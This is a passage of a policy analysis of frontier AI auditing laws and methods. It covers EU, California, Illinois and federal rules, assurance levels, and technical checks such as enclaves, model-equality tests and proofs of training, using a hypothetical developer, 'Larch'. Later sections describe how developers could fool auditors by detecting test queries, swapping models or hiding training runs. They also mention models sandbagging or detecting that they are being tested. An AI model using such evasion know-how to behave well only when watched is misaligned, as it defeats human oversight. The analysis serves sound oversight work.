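The EU's AI Act bases its requirements on the model. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, has capabilities that could pose systemic risk. The developer must evaluate such a model, but the act does not require an outside evaluation. Companies that sign the code of practice must have qualified independent evaluators test the model before they put it on the European market, in addition to carrying out their own tests.

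The code lets a signatory do without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is similarly safe to or safer than one that has already gone through the process. The second is when the signatory searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception allows for a shortage of evaluators, but it also gives a company that dislikes outside tests some reason to set demanding qualifications and search half-heartedly.

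Evaluators must know the particular risk, have experience testing models and be able to keep information secure. The signatory gives the evaluators' reports to the EU's AI Office along with its own report on the model. If it used no outside evaluators, it has to explain which exception applied. The public may see only a summary.

A European evaluator and an Illinois auditor could examine the same company and learn different things. The evaluator might find that Larch's model gives dangerous help with nerve agents, although Larch's own test found none. The auditor could confirm that Larch ran its test as promised and reported the result accurately, yet not discover that the test was too easy. But the evaluator might instead find the model harmless and never learn that Larch had ignored half of its security procedures.

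The European approach provides better evidence about adequacy, but the signatory, not the evaluator, decides whether the risk is acceptable. The AI Office can dispute that decision under the AI Act. A developer that refuses to sign the code has to comply with the act in some other way, which need not include outside evaluators.

### California's laws on auditors

Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on September 9, 2026. Mondaq, which publishes law firm briefings, describes California as the first state to regulate who may conduct AI audits. Neither law requires an audit. *SB 813* (2026), the enacted text published by GovBuddy, states that the chapter does not require anyone to hire a verifier or "to undergo a covered AI audit" in order to develop or operate AI in California.

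From January 1, 2029, AB 1405 prohibits anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without first registering with California's Government Operations Agency (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). To register, a firm must provide its business details, its certifications, the California laws under which it audits and a description of its procedures. The agency publishes this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Registered auditors must follow rules on independence and competence, and the agency can remove those who break them.

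A covered audit is an audit of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. For a frontier developer, the main state law is SB 53, which requires it to follow its own framework. A firm that checks whether Larch has the controls to follow its framework would therefore have to register. A laboratory that only tests whether Larch's model can help design a pathogen probably would not, although the public may learn more about the danger from its work.

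An earlier version of SB 813, analyzed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, had a wider definition that also included any assessment of a model "in accordance with an advanced safety standard". That wording, which the final text omits, would have covered audits of adequacy as well as compliance.

AB 1405 also requires the auditor's report to state its scope and results, suggest ways to fix any deficiencies, state whether the client followed its internal safety protocols, and disclose the audit's limitations, including any gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received. Illinois requires the report to include the methodology and the kind of information reviewed, but does not expressly require it to disclose what the auditor was unable to see. California's rule is better on this point, since a reader needs to know whether an auditor found nothing wrong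 or was not allowed to look. But the auditor gives the report to the client, and neither California law requires the client to publish it or send it to the state.

SB 813 adds a voluntary class of auditors called independent verification organizations. To qualify, an auditor must show the agency that it can assess an AI model's risks and choose suitable ways to measure them, and must submit the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. The agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards. Each auditor will report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods, its funding and changes to its governance, but not on its findings about particular models.

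California will therefore officially recognize experts in assessing AI risk before any California law requires developers to hire them. A company might still hire one voluntarily, partly because SB 813 makes an audit relevant, though not decisive, if someone later sues the company over harm.

Regulating auditors first makes sense if the alternative is a rush of bad audits, but few firms may train staff for work that nobody is required to buy. Illinois will create some demand from 2028, a year before California's compulsory registration begins. A firm that audits only for SB 315 may not have to register in California, because "state law" in a California statute most naturally means California law.

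Virginia's legislature also began with the auditors, passing HB 797, which requires a state commission to study how to license them, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, an advocacy group that contributed to the Illinois bill and testified on the California ones, expects Virginia's legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

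### The executive order and its expert group

Nine days after he signed the two laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up their implementation. The agency must now publish the criteria for verification organizations by May 1, 2027, eight months before the statutory deadline. It must complete key work on the registry by December 1, 2027, 13 months early, as Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reported. Auditors will probably be able to register from late 2027, but they will not have to until 2029, because a governor cannot change the date on which a statute starts to bind private firms.

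The order also asked a group of experts to consider changes to the law. According to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*, one proposal would place a verification organization inside each frontier company to conduct regular audits. Another would have outsiders verify the companies' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments against standards that a verification organization considered adequate. The group would also study a wider definition of reportable incidents and a "kill switch" for shutting down dangerous models. The kill switch proposal revived a duty in SB 1047, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) noted.

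The proposal on verification would have let private organizations decide what was adequate. On November 18, 2026, Newsom released recommendations from four experts: Jason Goldman, a former White House technology official; Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on law and AI; Alondra Nelson, who once led the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor and former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they instead want the state, rather than the companies, to set baseline standards that every AI company must follow. They would also require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment.

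This combines the two additions that SB 53 lacks. An auditor would check the developer against a public standard as well as its own promises, and Larch's two-page framework would fail if it fell below the baseline. Testing during training and development would also cover models that a company has not yet released. Somebody still has to write the baseline, which is the difficult part. The group suggests that the state refer to national and international standards, but most existing standards do not set an acceptable level of catastrophic risk.

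CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists several other recommendations from the group. California would license auditors, could revoke their licenses, and would consider assigning auditors to companies itself. Developers would report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and demonstrate that they can shut their models down. The state could order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees.

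None of this is law. Legislators could begin introducing bills on December 7, and a new governor, Xavier Becerra, will decide whether to sign them. Becerra promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority", but it is unclear how hard he will push for audits. Speaking for Anthropic, its chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, welcomed the group's attention to independent evaluation. He already supported outside checks before he joined the company, when he wrote *Trust but Verify* with Ziosi. The companies may find it harder to agree on a baseline that could stop a release.

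### Federal bills and the power to override the states

The FRONTIER Act would write both kinds of audit into federal law, requiring adequacy audits for the very largest developers and compliance audits for other large ones. This applies the harder judgment to the developers with the most money, but a company just below the threshold for adequacy audits could still pass its compliance audit with a framework that contains no substantive commitments.

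Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would have the Department of Energy run a testing program for advanced models and forbid developers to deploy a model unless they took part. The government would do much of the work that Illinois gives to private auditors. The much milder VET AI Act, from Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidelines for outside assessors. Any bill the current Congress has not passed will lapse when it ends on January 3, 2027. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, has won a seat in the next Congress and, according to CalMatters, has promised to introduce AI safety legislation there.

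A federal law might replace the state audits instead of adding to them. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order that "threatens to preempt state laws", according to the California Governor's Office's *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025). The order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but it could not repeal them without an act of Congress or a court ruling. In March 2026, the administration recommended that Congress authorize the federal government to override state AI rules, Tech Jacks Solutions reported. Congress had not passed such a law by the end of November.

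The FRONTIER Act, as currently drafted, would bar states from imposing new audit obligations on developers. If Congress passed it in that form, the effect on Illinois's audit duty would be uncertain. Illinois enacted the duty in 2026, but it does not begin until 2028, so developers could argue that it is still new. California's registry might be safer because it imposes obligations on auditors, not developers.

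Illinois's SB 315 also provides for a federal law that leaves state law in place. The state can designate such a law as equivalent, and a developer can then choose to comply with it instead. To qualify, the federal law must have incident reporting rules at least as strict as Illinois's and require independent audits of the developer's catastrophic risk assessment and incident reporting. Illinois's own audit clause is narrower, since it does not expressly cover incident reporting. A federal law that relied on government testing alone would probably not qualify, even if the tests revealed more about the models than a private audit of paperwork.

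## What an audit examines and how much confidence it gives

Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an auditor from 2028, but the act gives little guidance on which tests to run or how much evidence is enough. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and his co-authors, offers the most detailed answer. It proposes giving auditors deep and secure access to non-public information.

Brundage and co-authors' proposal applies to companies whose general-purpose AI is no more than a year behind the best in the world. The state laws count computing operations instead, so an efficient model could match the best models and still fall below the legal threshold. Brundage and co-authors prefer to go by performance because it is more closely related to risk. Their proposal mostly leaves out models whose weights anyone can download.

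### Four kinds of risk

The auditors would examine four kinds of risk. The first is misuse, such as a criminal using a model to plan a cyberattack. The second is unintended behavior, which ranges from an AI system deleting important files to humans losing control of it. The third, information security, covers theft of a model's weights or of customers' data, and sabotage of the model itself. The fourth, "emergent social phenomena", covers harms that develop between people and AI systems, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

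This list covers more than the state laws do. Brundage and co-authors judge that SB 53 and the RAISE Act fully cover information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behavior, and leave out the social harms. An auditor who checked only compliance with SB 53 would have little reason to ask whether Larch's chatbot had encouraged a teenager to hurt himself.

They tested the list on the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. It covered everything except incidents with other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, and incidents that did little damage. This is a fair check on ordinary harms, but past incidents can't show whether the list covers a catastrophe that has not happened yet. The list deliberately omits slow changes in society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, since an auditor could not easily trace them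 to something a company did or failed to do.

An auditor with three weeks to cover four kinds of risk would struggle to examine any of them in depth. The proposal therefore lets a single audit concentrate on one area, as long as other audits cover the rest and the report states what the auditor left out.

### Why the auditor examines the whole company

For each risk, the auditor would study the company's models and the software around them, its computing hardware, and its governance, meaning who makes decisions and how. The auditor would examine hardware partly because records of its use can reveal an undisclosed large training run. Studying governance helps the auditor decide how far to trust the other evidence. For example, a risk assessment deserves less trust if the person who wrote it would have lost a bonus by delaying the release.

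An auditor who tests only one model can be right about the model and wrong about the company, even though such an audit would be cheaper. Brundage and co-authors call this mistake an "abstraction error" and describe four ways to make it, all of which could happen at Larch.

Larch's auditor might test the public chatbot and find that it refuses to help with nerve agents. But Larch also runs a version without those restrictions for its own researchers and another for a drug company, and the auditor has seen neither. The report is accurate about the chatbot, which is Larch's safest system, but many readers will assume it covers all of Larch's systems.

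The product may also change after the audit. A week after the auditor leaves, Larch lets the chatbot run code and loosens a filter that had annoyed customers. The model's weights haven't changed, so Larch can truthfully say that an auditor tested this model, even though customers can now do things with it that the auditor never tried.

A model that seems safe on its own can be unsafe as part of a larger system. In an ordinary chat, Larch's model refuses to plan an attack on a hospital's network. Larch then builds an agent, a program that lets the model carry out long tasks by itself. The agent splits the attack into 40 small requests, and the model completes them all because each one looks harmless. An auditor who tested only the model would miss this danger. Testing only the model can also exaggerate the risk, because good controls can keep a dangerous model fairly safe.

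Finally, Larch might protect its product well but leave its model weights easy to steal. Customers need passwords and staff watch for abuse, but dozens of contractors can reach the research server that holds the weights. A thief who copied them could run the model without the product's safeguards. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, thieves have stolen AI research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

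These cases are a convincing argument against judging a company by one product, but they don't show that anybody knows how to judge a whole company. Stanford researcher Anka Reuel, one of Brundage's co-authors, told NPR that widening an evaluation from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds "a lot more sources of variance" to the result. "It's a mess," she said. Auditors may therefore get a precise answer from a narrow test that doesn't address the right question, and only a rough answer from a broad test that does. The proposal calls for research on a standard way to combine evidence about models, hardware and management. Until somebody develops one, the lead auditor will have to use judgment, and two good auditors may disagree.

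### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and co-authors sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) according to how much confidence the auditor's conclusion deserves, since three weeks of testing cannot support the same conclusion as three years of inspection. The level does not indicate how safe the company is. An audit at a very high level could establish that a company's safeguards are terrible.

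| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Estimated cost | $300,000–600,000 | About $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Access to models | Queries to several versions, with safety filters on or off | Partial view of the internals, samples of logs, and power to remove all safeguards | Everything, including weights and training data | Everything, with records that reveal tampering |
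| Access to the company | Organization chart, written statements, a few key staff | Safety cases, decision records, past incidents, staff from several departments | Any system, decision or relevant employee | The same, with inspections at short notice |
| Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 | Already possible | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs are rough guesses by the proposal's own account, but they are small compared with a large developer's revenue. Larch would spend at most 0.1% of its $600 million revenue on an AAL-1 audit. Automation could make audits cheaper, but auditors may want more computing power as models become more dangerous, which could cancel out the savings.

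The levels differ in large part by how much access the auditor has. With "black-box" access, an auditor can send a model questions and read its answers. "Gray-box" access adds a partial view of how the model produced them, such as its intermediate reasoning. "White-box" access lets the auditor examine everything, including the weights. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had only black-box access, often no more than an ordinary customer has.

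### One claim at each level

Suppose Larch writes in its transparency report that its new model cannot reliably help anyone carry out novel cyberattacks.

For an AAL-1 audit, a small team has three weeks and API access to the model. Larch lets the team switch off the safety filters, because a blocked answer could hide what the model can do. The team runs private hacking tests, tries some attacks of its own and talks to a few key employees. If the model writes working attack code under standard tests, the team will probably notice. If it doesn't, the team can report that it found no evidence against Larch's claim in three weeks. The team may have missed an ability that takes a skilled hacker months to draw out. It has also mostly relied on Larch's account of how the company trained the model and what other models it has.

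AAL-2 auditors stay for months and rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun a sample of Larch's own hacking evaluations, read the full safety case and look inside the model for signs of sandbagging. They compare statistical patterns in the model's output with those in the public product's output to confirm that customers are using the model the auditors tested. They also interview staff from several departments, and might learn that Larch announced the launch before the meeting to approve it. At this level, auditors can say whether Larch's results are reliable and whether it followed its release procedure. They also have a good chance of noticing if Larch published only its most reassuring test results.

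The chance of catching a misreported evaluation depends on the sample. Suppose Larch ran 40 evaluations and misreported four, and the auditors rerun eight chosen at random. The probability that they pick at least one of the four is about 61 percent. If Larch misreported only one, the probability falls to 20 percent. The auditors also can't pick an evaluation that Larch left off the list. At this level, they assume that their sample is representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them.

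At AAL-3, the auditors may look at anything. They stay for years, watch major decisions as Larch makes them, and compare the work its hardware has done with the training runs it has declared. If a large amount of computing is unexplained, they can ask what it was for, and may discover a separate hacking model that Larch built for internal use. Besides reporting on the new model, they can say that Larch has carried out no secret training run above an agreed size. But they still trust their monitoring equipment, so a company that tampered with it could fool them.

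AAL-4 auditors assume that Larch has the money and the will to cheat. They use surprise inspections and checks built into the hardware, methods strict enough to verify a treaty between the United States and China. They could find even a fairly small hidden training run or a secret copy of the model without safeguards, but they might still miss a completely new method of evasion.

As the level rises, the auditors become more confident that they have seen everything and that Larch has told the truth, but their confidence about whether a hacking test predicts what criminals will do with the model increases less.

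### From the contract to the report

An AAL-2 audit of Larch would start with a contract that sets out the scope, what the auditor may see, and how the two sides will settle disputes. The auditor would write down the questions, measures and pass marks before seeing any results, so nobody could change the pass marks later. Larch would not choose the methods, and the auditor could widen the inquiry if something worrying turned up.

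Next they have to arrange access without leaks. Larch could have the auditor work in its offices or on computers it monitors, and could divide its secrets among members of the audit team. Companies negotiating a merger use similar "clean teams" to study each other's confidential files. Some obstacles are legal. Privacy law protects certain training data, and export controls may prevent a foreign auditor from seeing some information.

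The auditor also has to keep its test questions private, because if Larch saw them, it could train its next model to answer them reassuringly. Brundage and co-authors want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on such material without consent. The auditor can also plant distinctive text in the tests and check later whether a new model has learned it. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has worked with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute to try out a system that protects both sides' secrets by running tests in a sealed-off part of a chip. So far they have tested it only on small models that were not in commercial use.

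The auditor runs the private tests, repeats the sample of Larch's evaluations, and compares the documents with employees' accounts. If Larch withholds something without a good reason, the auditor should count that against the company, as financial auditors do. Even full access doesn't guarantee a useful finding. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses this problem now that leading companies have promised to let outside evaluators into their operations.

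Larch then reads a draft. It can correct factual errors, supply missing evidence and object to conclusions, and the auditor keeps a record of the objections and the replies. The proposal also lets a company fix problems before the results are published. This is good for safety, but the published results may make the company look better than it did when the auditor examined it. The report should therefore list the serious problems that Larch fixed before publication.

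The final report gives the scope, the assurance level, the conclusions, the reasoning and any recommendations. Larch's board receives the full report, and a regulator may too. The public gets a summary and the auditor's statement that it is fair. An arbitrator can settle disputes over what to leave out. This is better than the Illinois rule, which lets the developer redact even the state's copy.

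A conclusion about a fast-changing product can go out of date within days, so each conclusion should state the conditions under which it holds, such as the model version and set of safety filters. If Larch materially changes these, the conclusion lapses or drops to a lower level until the auditor reviews it again. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests deep reviews of governance once or twice a year, extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automatic monitoring of the product in between. Under Illinois's annual audits, by contrast, Larch could release four models in a year and keep citing a report on the model that preceded them.

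Nobody has agreed on how large a change must be to count as material and invalidate an audit report. Larch would almost never have a valid report if every filter adjustment counted, but if only a new model did, it could let its chatbot run code and keep its clean report.

### Whether the forecasts have held

The forecast for AAL-2, early to mid-2026, depended on investment in standard methods and in ways of protecting companies' secrets. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether any developer has gone through a full AAL-2 audit, though the forecast concerned only when such audits would be feasible. But NPR reported at the end of September that outside evaluators still had no uniform rules and had much less power than the companies they assessed. At least one of the two conditions had therefore not been met, and the forecast looks optimistic.

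Demand for audits has grown faster than the methods for conducting them. In the same week, executives from six companies signed a White House document promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on safety practices. A company could arguably keep that promise with three weeks of AAL-1 testing.

The forecast dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 are still in the future. They deserve less trust than the AAL-2 date did, because Brundage and co-authors considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time of writing, and made both forecasts conditional on large investments starting soon.

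### Whether AAL-1 is an audit

The proposal recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A leading company might be, for example, one that in the past year produced a system less than three months behind the best at the time.

Brundage and co-authors concede that AAL-1 work would not qualify as an audit by the standards of some other professions. They use the word anyway because the work provides better evidence than a company's own assessment, but almost any competent outside test does too. Their definition of frontier AI auditing calls for deep access to non-public information, whereas an AAL-1 team gets only limited access and accepts most of what the company says. Accountants would call something like this a review, which gives less assurance than an audit.

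Calling an assessment an "audit" affects how much people trust it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) warned that people use "auditing", "evaluation" and "red-teaming" interchangeably, and that the words could lose their meaning. Even in finance, where the terms are precise, many people wrongly believe that an audit guarantees there was no fraud. If Larch could advertise itself as "audited" after three weeks of queries, customers would probably assume the auditor had checked far more than it had. A legislature could reserve the word "audit" for AAL-2 and above, or require companies to state the level whenever they mention an audit.

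AAL-1 would probably not satisfy the Illinois act, which requires the auditor to assess the developer's internal controls. An AAL-1 team learns little about a company beyond the one system it tests. AAL-1 is still a sensible minimum for developers that would otherwise have no outside check.

### Whether AAL-2 can support a legal threshold

AAL-2 is probably enough if the law requires particular safeguards, such as two-person approval for copying weights, because a company would have to forge a lot of paperwork to mislead auditors who have its logs and can interview its staff.

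A capability threshold is harder to audit. If Larch's model is slightly over the threshold, the company could lose months of sales, so it has a strong reason to hide the result from auditors who assume it is honest. Brundage and co-authors say that higher assurance levels may be appropriate where companies have strong incentives to cut corners, and a legal threshold creates such an incentive.

A strict cap on probability would be harder still. Suppose the law limits the yearly risk of a catastrophe to one in a million, and an auditor confirms Larch's estimate that its model just meets the limit. Suppose there is also a 1 percent chance that Larch deceived the auditor and the true risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then:

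0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

This risk is 11 times the limit, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the audit was wrong. Even if the chance of deception were one in a thousand, the overall risk would be about twice the limit. An audit can establish that a risk is tiny only if the audit itself is extremely unlikely to fail.

Because no one can yet carry out an AAL-3 audit, a legislature could require AAL-2 for now, punish companies severely for lying to auditors, and raise the required level once better methods exist. The penalties would give employees who knew about a hidden model a reason not to help conceal it, though they would not reveal the model to auditors.

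The levels would also need sharper definitions before a statute could refer to them. The proposal calls them "preliminary sketches", and they overlap. AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits can both last a few months. The glossary classifies seeing the model's intermediate reasoning as gray-box access, yet AAL-1 auditors see that reasoning with access that the proposal labels black-box. Larch and a regulator could easily disagree about which level of audit had taken place.

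The proposal also doesn't specify the risk threshold. Brundage and co-authors mention that governments could set a level of risk and let private bodies find efficient ways to stay below it, but they don't recommend a particular approach.

### Rival designs

The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry group, describes a more modest role for outsiders in its report on third-party assessments (2025). Some assessors use a different method to check whether a developer's safety conclusions hold up. Others supply expertise or extra staff during busy periods of testing, work that the Forum acknowledges is less about judging safety claims. Both are useful, but a chemist who spends two weeks helping Larch write better tests has not audited Larch. If a law counted any outside involvement as an assessment, the company could choose the least demanding kind.

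Fathom, the nonprofit that campaigns for licensed private verifiers, wants more direct testing. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes verifiers using their own tools to examine models for catastrophic dangers, and compares this to a crash test. Like the outside tests in the European code, this could expose a dangerous model at a company with perfect paperwork. But a car manufacturer sells thousands of nearly identical cars, while Larch can alter its product the day after the test and keep a riskier version for its own staff. Verifiers would have to repeat their tests and look beyond the public product, and would then be doing much of what Brundage proposes. Fathom would also let companies decide whether to take part, in return for a trusted label and more legal certainty, so the least careful developer could decline.

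*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) sets five requirements for a good assessment method. The method should examine both a company's process and the outcomes, cover every stage of an AI system's life, give assessors clear instructions, lead to concrete recommendations, and be backed by evidence that it works in practice. The AALs are weakest on the last requirement. Brundage and co-authors suggest measuring whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, but they report no such trial of the AALs.

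The Center for Democracy and Technology lists eight factors it considers necessary for effective outside assessment. It warns that a badly designed system could miss the most consequential ways AI creates risk and neglect the harms that affect people most. Brundage's fourth category, which includes emotional dependence and self-harm, would bring some of those harms into an audit. The Illinois auditors will have no duty to look for them, because the act covers only catastrophic risk.

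## Checking claims when the developer may be deceiving the auditor

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of cheating on emissions tests. Software in the company's diesel cars used clues such as steering wheel position to recognize a laboratory test and turn the pollution controls fully on, so regulators' instruments accurately measured low emissions. On the road, the software weakened the controls, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy a year earlier by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

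In the podcast *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026), Brundage calls the AI version of this the "Volkswagen problem". An AI developer could cheat more easily than a carmaker, because the auditor's questions usually go to the developer's own servers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest company trying to save money could compare each incoming question with known test questions, send the matches to the genuine model and answer the rest with a cheaper one. Larch, with a different motive, might show the auditor a version trained to refuse dangerous requests and sell customers a less restricted one.

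Larch could also hide a training run or leave its worst test results out of the files. In an AAL-2 audit, the auditor assumes that the company is not doing any of this. An auditor who drops that assumption needs a different method for each kind of deception.

### Whether customers get the model the auditor tested

Asking a model its name doesn't help an auditor much in checking which model a developer is running. Cai and colleagues found that models could usually identify only their family and developer, and that a hidden instruction could make several of them identify themselves as a rival's model. The researchers also trained classifiers to distinguish a model's writing from that of a compressed copy, which stores the same weights less precisely, but the classifiers did no better than guessing.

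*Model Equality Testing* (2024) proposes a statistical test that compares answers from the public service with answers from a trusted copy of the model. The auditor measures how much the two sets differ and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. The test needs only text, but when Cai and colleagues tried it on smaller models, it detected a compressed version less than 20 percent of the time.

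The auditor can do much better with the model's weights and the random numbers behind each answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible token a score, adds random noise generated from a starting number called a seed, and picks the highest total. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, rerun this process on a trusted copy with the same seed. For each token they calculate

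gap = (total for the token the trusted copy picks) − (total for the token the service sent)

The gap is zero if the two agree. The auditor averages the gap over many tokens and compares the average with the range from honest runs.

The auditor has to allow a range because the same model can give slightly different results even when the service runs it honestly. Chips round numbers, and the order of the calculations changes with the workload. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model answered the same question 1,000 times, always choosing its most likely token, and produced 80 different answers. With a shared seed, though, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. The method identified a heavily compressed model almost perfectly from 300 tokens. Small changes to the sampling settings were harder to detect when the service and the auditor used different chips.

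The main obstacle for Larch's auditor is getting a trusted copy of the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, but Larch keeps its weights secret, and an AAL-2 auditor doesn't receive them. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) observes that outsiders typically see only a fixed interface to a commercial service.

Larch might also cheat only occasionally. *API-TAIL* (2026) identifies rare substitution as the hard case because most answers do come from the advertised model. If Larch gives the less restricted version to one customer in 50, an auditor who examines conversations from 100 randomly chosen customers has a 13 percent chance of finding none who received it. Conversations that customers volunteer are better evidence than the auditor's own questions, because Larch gave those answers without knowing that anyone would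 check them.

Tests can also lead to false accusations. According to *CertClaim* (2026), existing tests compare a service with the claimed model in a single configuration, so they can flag an honest provider's new settings as a different model. *API-TAIL* instead tests against a set of legitimate configurations. If Larch chooses the set, it could include the version it wants to hide.

### Secure enclaves and hardware attestation

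A secure enclave lets an auditor test a model without seeing its weights and without showing the developer the questions. It is a sealed part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so even the machine's owner can't read the contents. The chip also calculates a hash of the software inside, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs this hash with a secret key to produce an attestation.

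Larch and its auditor would first write the test program using dummy data, and both would approve the code. Each would check the attestation to confirm that the enclave had loaded that code and nothing else. Larch would then send its weights and the auditor would send its questions, both encrypted. The enclave would run the test, release only the results both sides had agreed to release, and erase the rest.

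*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes OpenMined's 2024 trial of this procedure with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. GPT-2, a 2019 model that anyone can download, stood in for Anthropic's secret model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call, but moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. Most of the time went into agreeing on what to run, which would probably take much longer if the secrets were real and two companies' lawyers were involved.

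Google DeepMind has since tried the method with real secrets. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the tests in August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. AVERI and then Singapore's AI Safety Institute put unpublished questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a commercial model. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the questions or answers. This is progress, although Flash-Lite is a small model designed to be cheap, and neither announcement gives the scores. NIST, the US standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on secure evaluations, partly to inform voluntary standards.

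A test in an enclave shows that a particular file got a particular score, but Larch could still sell a different file. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to prevent this. After the audit, the enclave publishes a signed record that links the model's hash to its result. The public service also runs in an enclave, which loads a model only if its hash matches the record and attaches to every answer a signed statement that it came from the audited model. A customer could check that statement without trusting Larch.

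Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and ran 500 questions from each of three standard tests. Their enclave had no graphics processor, the kind of chip that normally runs AI, and produced fewer than two tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, or about 48 times as much. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the cost of an ordinary processor without the enclave.) They expect enclaves on graphics processors to reduce the extra cost to perhaps five times. Trask and colleagues cite a slowdown of less than 5 percent for the Nvidia chip in their trial. Cost may therefore stop mattering much for small models, but the largest models need many chips working together, and the traffic between those chips could leak secrets.

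Everyone must also trust the company that made the hardware. Researchers have broken into enclaves, for example by measuring side effects of a calculation or interfering with memory. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' enclaves, so that a forger would have to defeat all of them, but a single broken enclave could then leak the weights.

Attestation already protects privacy in commercial AI services. Google Cloud (2026) describes a platform it built with Apple to run Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes users' AI requests. Even there, outsiders check only part of the system. Ten consultants from the security firm NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing a similar Google service, but the review excluded the underlying enclave platform.

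None of these checks would catch a model that behaves well because it detects that it is being tested. An enclave hides the questions from Larch's staff, but the model still receives them and could detect the test from their content.

### Hidden training runs and missing results

A tamper-evident log could reveal evaluations that Larch left off the list it gave its auditor. Larch's computers would automatically record every evaluation as it started and finished, and each entry would include a hash of the entry before it. Larch would send the newest hash to the auditor every day. If someone deleted a bad result from March, the later hashes would no longer match the auditor's copies. The auditor could compare the log with Larch's transparency report and ask about every evaluation that the report didn't mention. However, Larch could still hide an embarrassing test by running it on a computer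 that isn't connected to the log.

A proof of training does something similar for the model itself. In one possible design, Larch saves the model's weights at 1,000 points during training and gives the auditor hashes of each saved version and of the training data. The auditor reruns the training for a random selection of the intervals between saved points and checks that each result is close to the next saved version. This would show that the model came from the data and methods Larch described.

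The auditor has to rerun a lot of training to catch a small lie. If Larch falsified 10 of the 1,000 intervals and the auditor reran 50, the auditor would have about a 40 percent chance of picking at least one false interval. For a run at the legal threshold of 10^26 operations, rerunning those 50 intervals would take 5 × 10^24 operations. Rounding differences also make it hard to decide how closely a rerun must match the original. The proof covers only the models that Larch declares, so the auditor would have no record to check for a secret model.

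Zero-knowledge proofs are mathematical proofs that a calculation followed certain rules, and they reveal nothing else about it. In principle, they would let an auditor check a developer's claim without rerunning the calculation or seeing the data. *DiFR* cites a system that takes 2,646 seconds to prove one token from a model with 7 billion weights. At that speed, proving a 300-token answer would take about nine days, and training a frontier model requires far more computation than answering a question. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends more research on these proofs, which seems right, but legislatures should not yet write laws that depend on them.

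### Accounting for computing power

An auditor can look for a secret model by adding up what a company's chips could have done and subtracting what it says they did. Suppose a developer much larger than Larch has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and they average 40 percent of that speed. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the total is:

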